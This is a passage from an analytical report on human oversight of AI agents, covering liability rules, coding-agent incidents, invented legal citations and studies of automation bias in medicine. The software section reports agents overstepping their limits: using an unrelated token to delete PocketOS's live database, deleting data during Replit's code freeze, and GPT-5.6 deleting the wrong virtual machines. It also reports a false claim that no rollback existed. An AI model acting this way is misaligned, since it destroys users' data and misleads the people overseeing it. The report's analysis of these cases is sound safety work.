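The definition of full autonomy has also become hard to apply. Mitchell and colleagues define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now write and run new code every day, but often inside a test environment that they can't leave, so these agents arguably don't qualify. On that reading, their position is close to the case for strong limits around an agent, and doesn't require a licensed person to approve each decision. If the definition is read more broadly, their position would rule out many products that programmers already rely on, and "no clear benefit" would be hard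 to defend.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human control, but those people had other instruments to consult, while someone who sees only an agent's recommendation and an "approve" button has nothing to check the recommendation against.

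### A signature without time to check

A responsible person may serve mainly to take the blame. If a clinic asks a pharmacist to approve 400 of an agent's refills in an eight-hour shift, the pharmacist has 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks. The pharmacist may not have the patient's full record or the authority to slow the queue. If a patient is harmed, the clinic can point to the pharmacist's signature. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

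Article 14 only partly deals with this problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A developer can warn a pharmacist about automation bias, but the clinic sets the workload. Article 26 requires the clinic to provide "necessary support" but leaves it free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for a review.

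Supporters of personal responsibility reply that liability will push employers to provide the time and tools. That depends on how much of the harm the employer pays for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent handles 10,000 refills a year and gets 1% of them wrong. A pharmacist who spends one minute on each refill catches 50 of the 100 errors, and one who spends five minutes catches 90. The extra time comes to about 667 hours, or $40,000 at $60 an hour, and catches 40 more errors. It saves the clinic money only if each uncaught error costs the clinic more than $1,000.

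If each error does $5,000 of harm and every patient claims in full, the longer check saves the clinic $200,000 in claims. If only one patient in ten claims, it saves $20,000 but costs $40,000, so a clinic that considers only money will keep the one-minute check. If the pharmacist alone has to pay the claims, the clinic saves nothing.

The reply is therefore strongest in law, where opponents and judges look up precedents and the firm usually shares the penalty. It is weaker in medicine, where a patient may never learn that a dose was wrong. There is some evidence from finance that a duty to supervise isn't enough by itself. Financial firms already had supervisory duties, but Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that they are using AI more than ever and that few have clear policies on human oversight. They may write better policies once regulators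 start to penalise them.

Legislators can also make developers liable. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) holds the makers of defective software, including AI systems, responsible for certain kinds of harm even if nobody was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (Product Law Perspective, 2026), and companies can't exclude this liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A patient injured by a defective agent would no longer have to show that a doctor was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. The directive would not have helped Moffatt, or a company like PocketOS that lost a business database.

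None of the duties in the table requires a reviewer to catch a minimum share of errors. An employer could measure the share that reviewers catch by planting known errors among the agent's outputs, as researchers do in experiments on human checking. If pharmacists with 72 seconds per refill missed half of the planted errors, the clinic would know they needed more time and would find it harder to blame a pharmacist for the next missed error.

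## Software engineering: can a wrong action be undone?

Unlike a pharmacist who misses a wrong dose, a programmer who misses a bug can often undo the damage within minutes by restoring the previous version of the program. That difference helps explain why software companies took up agents early and gave them so much freedom.

Programmers developed ways to catch and undo errors long before AI, because people write bugs too. Automated tests run the code and compare the results with the right answers, which also gives an agent outside feedback on its work. A version control system such as Git keeps every earlier state of the code. Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that tests or reviewers can reject before it joins the main program. If a bad change gets through, engineers can revert it with another change that cancels it. Most errors therefore waste little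 more than computing time.

Version control protects code, but not everything the code can reach. A live database changes whenever a customer places an order, so restoring last night's copy loses today's orders, and sometimes there is no copy. An agent that holds credentials (the passwords and access tokens that let programs into other systems) can act on those systems without a pull request.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a year, gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs $100 to revert. The errors cost $10,000. If one further action in 10,000 destroys a database worth $500,000, the total rises to $510,000, although the error rate has barely moved. (These figures are invented.)

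### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch (a login that didn't work as expected). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held live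 data, in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the volume's backups had apparently gone too, and the newest other copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, which let customers use the software again but without any of the bookings made since. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, Crane announced in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that Railway had recovered the data.

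Published accounts disagree about the date. Crane says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, after the news had spread.

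The OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, also mentions a 30-hour outage, which Crane's post doesn't quite support. When Crane wrote the post, Crane had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was already running on the old copy. Full recovery took two to three days.

Railway gives its version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the main events but differs from the founder's account on two points that matter for preventing a repeat.

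| | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token had full powers | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them on the same volume, so they went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups off site |
| Deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate by this route, but customers using the website had 48 hours to undo it |

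Railway is the better source on its own backups, since it recovered the data. But Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a careful customer would also have concluded that the backups were gone. Each company also had a reason to blame the other.

Crane is the only source for other details, including the credential mismatch and the file where the agent found the token. The evidence for why the agent acted is weaker still. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what led to the action, so this text, which news reports called a confession, does not independently confirm that the agent guessed. A guess would, however, fit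 the recorded request.

### Replit and Kiro

A similar incident happened before the one at PocketOS. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results from the database. It also wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

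The other well-known case happened inside Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one region.

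The two accounts are compatible. In Reason's terms, the excessive permission was a latent condition, and the deletion was the mistake that exposed it. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same thing, but that doesn't make Kiro's choice a good one. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it didn't see the permission as the only thing to fix.

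### Do newer models still do this?

Newer models have made similar mistakes, but one widely reported case was wrongly blamed on AI. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, a failed backup and no AI involvement. Editors had to recut the season from the raw footage.

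The best-documented recent case involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that the model had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, explained that the model had tried to redefine $HOME, the setting for the location of a user's personal files, to get a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal files by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to the computer and switched off its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI considered such deletions extremely rare but unacceptable even in that mode, and promised more safeguards.

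Later that month, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal web project, according to a Reddit post by the developer recounted in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The agent was using Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, a scratch copy that it empties at the start of every run, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared entirely because the agent's files were out of date and didn't include them. Prisma has confirmed that its tool empties the shadow database without prompting the user, and that one address in the wrong field can silently erase real data.

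The agent detected this mistake itself. It stopped, checked the damage and reported to the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources held most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

The evidence from the autumn is weaker. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that the poster has since removed. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, the user lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in costs. Neither report has the kind of confirmation that OpenAI gave for the July deletions.

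### What the cases have in common

| | What the agent could do | What went wrong | Who noticed | Cost | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change the live database | Deleted it during a freeze | The user | Lost work and a scare | Yes, by rollback |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Use an engineer's permissions on a live system | Deleted and rebuilt the environment | Not reported | 13 hours without a spending tool in one region | Yes |
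| PocketOS, April 2026 | Use any token it could find | Deleted the live volume | The founder, within ten minutes | Days of manual work for PocketOS and its customers | Yes, by the host after two to three days |
| Codex, July 2026 | Run any command on the user's computer | Deleted personal files | Users | Lost files in a handful of reports | Unclear |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Run any command on the live database | Emptied 22 tables | The agent, within minutes | An unplanned rebuild | Mostly |

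At PocketOS and Replit, the agent met an obstacle, guessed how to get past it without checking, and had enough access for the guess to cause a deletion. The other cases fit this pattern less closely. Nothing was blocking Codex when it needed a temporary folder, and Kiro apparently deleted exactly what it meant to. But all five agents had broader permissions than their tasks required, including one that only had to compare two database structures but was able to empty the live database.

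Most of the owners recovered their data, but some were lucky. Lemkin nearly believed the agent's claim that no rollback existed, and Crane depended on backups that Railway's customers couldn't see. Recovery can also come too late to prevent harm. The restored bookings didn't help anyone who had already been at a rental counter on Saturday morning. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on how quickly someone can restore the data, as well as on whether a copy exists.

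### Why written rules failed

Lemkin's freeze was an explicit order, and the agent broke it. The rules at PocketOS failed less obviously. One of them, as the agent there quoted it, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent sent a request to a hosting company instead of using Git. Whoever wrote the rule had presumably not thought of that. A sensible employee would have applied the rule to anything equally destructive, but a model may not.

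OpenAI found this tendency in GPT-5.6 before releasing it. In the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, OpenAI attributed the tendency to "interpreting user instructions too permissively" (quoted in Hyrax, 2026), meaning that the model treated anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one internal test, a user asked it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7. To stop such a model with written rules, a user would have to list every dangerous action in advance.

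Even a complete list would fail when the agent is wrong about what it is acting on. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is true, it believed it was deleting test data. Opus 5 treated a live database as a scratch copy. An agent that obeyed "never delete live data" could have made both mistakes. A person might also have approved the command that Opus 5 ran, because the "diff" in its name suggests that it only compares things, but a read-only login would have stopped it.

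Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real barrier has to be in the systems the agent calls. Railway accepted much of this and changed the route the agent had used, so that every deletion now waits 48 hours before it becomes permanent.

### A company that doubled its output

Everyday coding looks much better than these incidents suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of them carried the company's "created by AI" label.

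Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the code. He et al. reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is also the best evidence here that an agent's errors can do little harm when its work is covered by tests and version history. But the company was an unusually favourable place to try this, with no cap on AI spending and a lot of new code.

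Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, so engineers were undoing more work than before even though reverts did not grow as a share of changes. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but it is unclear from the study whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

Someone also has to notice an error before reverting it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and engineers notice and revert half of them, or 2% of all changes. If the faulty share rises to 6% and engineers catch only a third, they still revert 2% of changes, but the share of changes that leave a fault in the program doubles from 2% to 4%. These numbers are hypothetical, but human review did decline at the company. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% of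 pull requests and may have caught some of what people missed.

Reviewers at other companies have also become less attentive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. On changes without traceable AI use, the figure was 46%.

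The reverted share also counts a misspelt label the same as a fault that exposes customers' passwords, and it leaves out slow damage such as code that nobody understands any more. It is no use for the incidents in the table. The PocketOS agent never submitted its deletion as a pull request, so there was nothing to revert, and a company could lose its database this way without its reversion rate getting worse.

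### Which view fits best

These cases mostly support the view that the harm depends on the system around the agent. Railway's 48-hour delay would have reduced the PocketOS disaster to a nuisance without any change to the model, and a sandbox would have kept Codex away from personal files. However, this argument is made in hindsight, and narrow permissions also prevent useful work, since an agent that can't touch a live system can't repair it when it fails overnight.

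Better models have helped, but not steadily. PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. In later tests of realistic browsing and office work, it found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, including ones that lose data. These changes between releases are a reason to measure this tendency separately, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, and for employers not to assume that an upgrade is safer.

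Making a person responsible did little to protect the data in these cases. Crane and Lemkin owned the data and had every reason to protect it, but nobody can stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. A responsible person can do more beforehand by checking what the agent's credentials allow and whether the backups work. The surest way to check both is to build a copy of the live system, delete its database with the agent's own credentials, and time how long a full recovery takes.

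## Law: do people catch the errors they are asked to check?

Courts work slowly enough for people to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Weeks usually pass between the filing of a brief and the judge's ruling, which gives the lawyer who signed it, the opposing lawyers and the judge's staff time to look up the cases it cites. Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes, and the lawyer has a duty to do so before signing. In nearly all known incidents, the tool only wrote text and a person filed it, so someone who was supposed to check each false citation failed to catch it.

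### How a model invents a case

A US case citation such as "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" lists the parties, the volume and series of law reports, the first page of the decision, the page that supports the point, the court and the year.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and it has seen so many citations that it almost always gets the form right. The likeliest text is usually correct for a famous case, but for an obscure point of law, the model may never have seen a case that fits. A plausible pair of surnames and a page number are still likely text, so unless the model declines to answer, which current models do at very different rates, it cites a case that doesn't exist.

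The way people ask can make this worse. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 and other public models gave false answers to legal questions at least 58% of the time and often accepted a user's mistaken assumptions. A tenant who asks for cases proving that landlords must give 90 days' notice may get some even if no such rule exists. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers may be especially exposed to such errors, because they describe their claims in everyday terms and start from popular misconceptions.

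A tool that searches a legal database before answering is less likely to invent a case, but it can misread the cases it finds. For example, it might report the losing side's argument as the court's decision. This kind of error is harder to spot than an invented case, which a checker can catch by searching for it. A misread case is real, so its name, court and date all match, and the checker has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the sentence in the brief.

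Some lawyers don't check for errors even after a warning. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, a lawyer learned that quotations in a brief did not exist. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the cited cases were real, but the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks and left the false account of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In November 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

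### From one brief to 2,334 cases

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases. When Judge P. Kevin Castel asked for copies, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also written. He sanctioned them in June 2023 (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and set the penalty at $5,000.

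The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting similar cases in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where AI use is only alleged. The database had 712 cases in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

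The most detailed recent breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, which analysed the database on 12 October.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2,184 |
| Outside the US | 692 |
| US | 1,492 |
| US, people representing themselves | 885 |
| US, lawyers | 587 |
| US, others, such as judges and expert witnesses | About 20 |

US cases involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

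The worldwide total is still growing, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and doesn't think the number of cases is high, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, the improvement owes more to the software than to the people checking its output. But the recent counts may be too low, because new decisions may take time to reach the database and judges who have seen many such filings may no longer bother to write about them.

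### What the count can't show

Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, so the 2,334 cases can't be converted into an error rate. The database also omits false citations that no one noticed. It covers the US best because court records are easier to get there, and it counts a mild warning the same as a suspension. Courts imposed a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. In most of those 587 cases, the decision doesn't identify the AI tool.

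Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, searched millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 for false citations. They found that about 6% of citations were defective every year, with no jump after ChatGPT's release, so people evidently make many citation errors without AI.

AI could still have had an effect. If 1,000 of the filings each contained five invented cases, the extra 5,000 errors would be hard to notice among millions of citations. Errors also differ in severity. If a lawyer types page 659 instead of 695, the citation is defective, but a reader can usually still find the case. Sobel and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to tell human slips from AI inventions at this scale. Their result is good evidence that invented cases were a small share of all citations up to 2025, but weak evidence about how often AI-drafted briefs contain them.

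### Large firms and judges

Large firms have more staff to check filings, but they have made the same mistakes. Morgan & Morgan, a large US injury firm, filed motions in Wyoming citing eight cases that its in-house AI platform had invented. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a judge elsewhere later held the invented citations against one of the lawyers, who had asked to appear in another case. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* lists Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York firm, among those criticized for invented citations.

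Some lawyers wrongly assume that the software has checked the citations. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted citing non-existent authorities across eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI tool believed that it checked citations itself and was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a paid legal database (Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*).

Other lawyers have had too little time to check. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, as Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. This leniency gives other lawyers less reason to refuse a brief they have no time to read.

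Judges are the last check, and a few have issued rulings containing invented material. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors. The judges later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Neither draft had gone through the usual review. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts four US cases involving judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026.

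### Error rates of the tools

Companies that sell legal research software have claimed that their tools avoid the problem by searching real cases first. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested this claim at Stanford with about 200 legal questions fixed in advance. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main US providers, gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone. The test counted an answer as false if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so the figures are not rates of invented cases. Both companies have since changed their products.

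Courts still find invented cases in filings prepared with software made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool. Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 US cases that name such software and about 57 that name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but without usage figures these counts don't show which is safer.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a newer independent test of ordinary chatbots, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They based the requests on real filings that had contained invented cases, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases.

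| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | About 25% | Over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o version (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 74% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster in briefs on obscure subjects, which would lower the chance for a typical brief.

The rise after 2024 may come partly from a change in the cases that models cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while later models cited more cases per document and less famous ones, which are more useful to a lawyer but harder to recall correctly. The study gives reason not to assume that each new model will be more accurate, but its newest model is a year old, and it leaves out real cases that the models misdescribed.

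### Experiments on checking

The legal writer Bryan Garner notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check citations. Psychologists and doctors have done closer studies of checking.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job leaves people with its hardest parts. Designers automate what they understand and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But people are bad at watching a process that rarely goes wrong, and without practice they lose the skills they need to take over. A lawyer who used to research briefs and now only reads them is in a similar position, though the lawyer, unlike a power station operator, can finish checking before acting.

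Wrong advice can make experts perform worse than they would alone. In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and about 11 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Images showing which part of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop in accuracy.

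*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice that came with sources, as legal research does. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw an AI tool's answers with passages from textbooks or guidelines, rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

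In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and the tool was wrong.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the tool's answer | 8 | 15 |
| None supported it | 23 | 2 |

The physicians seem to have mistaken passages on the right disease for proof, and someone reading a brief might make the same mistake with a real case on the right subject. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have been persuaded first and then rated the passages generously.

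Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were less easily swayed. In 560 assessments of tumour samples with AI advice, they switched sides of a treatment threshold to match the AI only 67 times, but 38 of those switches (about 7% of all assessments) were from right to wrong. The advice was right in many of the 560 assessments, so the pathologists must have followed the AI more than 7% of the time when its advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

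The evidence on lost skill is thinner. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This fits Bainbridge's prediction, but the study covered only 19 doctors, with 1,443 patients, and was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Lawyers may lose research skills in the same way, a reasonable worry that still needs testing.

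### Designs that make checking work better

One way to reduce over-reliance, listed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with only explaining the AI's advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. Answering first doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians also did so and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers.

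Another way to help people catch errors is to make checking much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people in total solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made spotting a wrong answer much quicker than solving the maze. In law, confirming that a case exists is much easier than doing the original research, but confirming what the case decided often means repeating much of that research.

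Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some false case summaries from earlier models, and measured how many errors AI agents with access to a free case database could find.

| Error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
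| Wording of a quotation changed | 95% | 72% |
| Case does not say what the brief claims | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

The first row probably overstates how well people catch non-existent cases. The researchers' fake cases cited series of law reports that don't exist, whereas cases invented by chatbots usually cite a real series. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because the page numbers for many decisions are available only in paid databases.

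GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude Code. Half the excerpts from briefs contained planted errors. Ordinary briefs have fewer errors, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false. A lawyer could still run such a checker before filing and look up every case it flags, but would also have to read the cases it doesn't flag, since even GPT-5 missed about one in six false descriptions.

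### Who pays, and what an appeal can repair

| | What the AI tool did | What went wrong | Who noticed | Cost | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Supplied cases for a brief | The cases did not exist | The opponent's lawyers, after two weeks | $5,000 penalty | Yes, before the judge relied on them |
| Judge Neals's order, 2025 | Helped an intern with research | The order contained false quotations | A party's lawyers, within a month | Delay | Yes, the judge withdrew it |
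| *Payne v. State*, Georgia, 2026 | Not reported | False citations involving a prosecutor and a trial judge | Not reported | The prosecutor's six-month ban from the state's top court | Yes, that court vacated the order |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, 2026 | Not reported | False quotations and a false account of real cases | Not reported | $2,500 | Not by the first correction |

A lawyer's false citations may harm the client more than the lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute because of fictitious citations (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York federal court that entered a default judgment as punishment, so a party lost without a decision on the merits. In another New York case, a lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate,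 but the court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the rest. People without lawyers also risk losing. An Iowa appeals court treated one such litigant's arguments as abandoned because they lacked valid authority.

When a filing cites cases that don't exist, the opposing side pays its lawyers to search for them. Courts sometimes order the side that cited the cases to reimburse that expense, and one award exceeded $55,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The median payment in US cases where a lawyer had to pay was $3,000. Opposing lawyers can also miss the false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 but awarded the opposing side no fees, noting that the opposing lawyers had not flagged the false citations either (TrustCitation).

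An invented case can harm the law itself if it gets into a judgment that later lawyers cite. *Ghosts at the Gate* warns that such cases could gain respect through repetition. Science has a similar problem on a much larger scale, and a scientific paper has no opponent with a reason to look up every reference. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates that papers posted or published in 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, and finds that moderators and journals caught only a fraction.

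Appeals can reverse some of the damage. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on non-existent authorities. But someone has to notice the error before the deadline and pay for the appeal, and a false account of a real case may go unnoticed.

An appeal is least useful for errors of omission. If a tool leaves out the client's best argument, the brief may contain no false citation for anyone to find. Appeal courts generally refuse to consider arguments that a party didn't raise at trial, so the client may never be able to use the missing argument, even if a new lawyer notices it later.

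## Healthcare: is the agent safer than the care it would replace?

Omissions are a bigger problem in medicine than in law, because they make up most of the serious errors researchers find in AI tools' medical advice. But doctors leave things out too, and many patients wait weeks for a doctor or never see one. A tool with a high error rate may therefore be better than the care a patient would otherwise get, but one that replaces a careful pharmacist may be worse even if its error rate is low.

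The harm also depends on what happens to the tool's output. A recommendation has no effect until someone follows it. A drafted note goes into the patient's record, where a missing allergy can mislead anyone who reads it later. An order for a drug or a scan takes effect unless a nurse, pharmacist or technician stops it, and a renewed prescription can keep a patient on the same drug for another three months. Researchers have published far more about recommendations than about orders or renewals.

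### Errors in real consultations

A family doctor with a puzzling case can write to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 such exchanges at Stanford Health Care, ten in each of ten specialties. They changed details that might identify patients and added ten variants of each case for which the right advice should stay the same.

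For each case, the researchers listed the steps a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors rated each step from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good plan should include the step, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a plan should not include the step, so recommending it is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the step the most extreme rating.

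In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving it as a slower infusion, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 general AI models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following the advice as given could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. All the models did worse on the variants, and Rabanser and colleagues found a similar weakness when they reworded requests.

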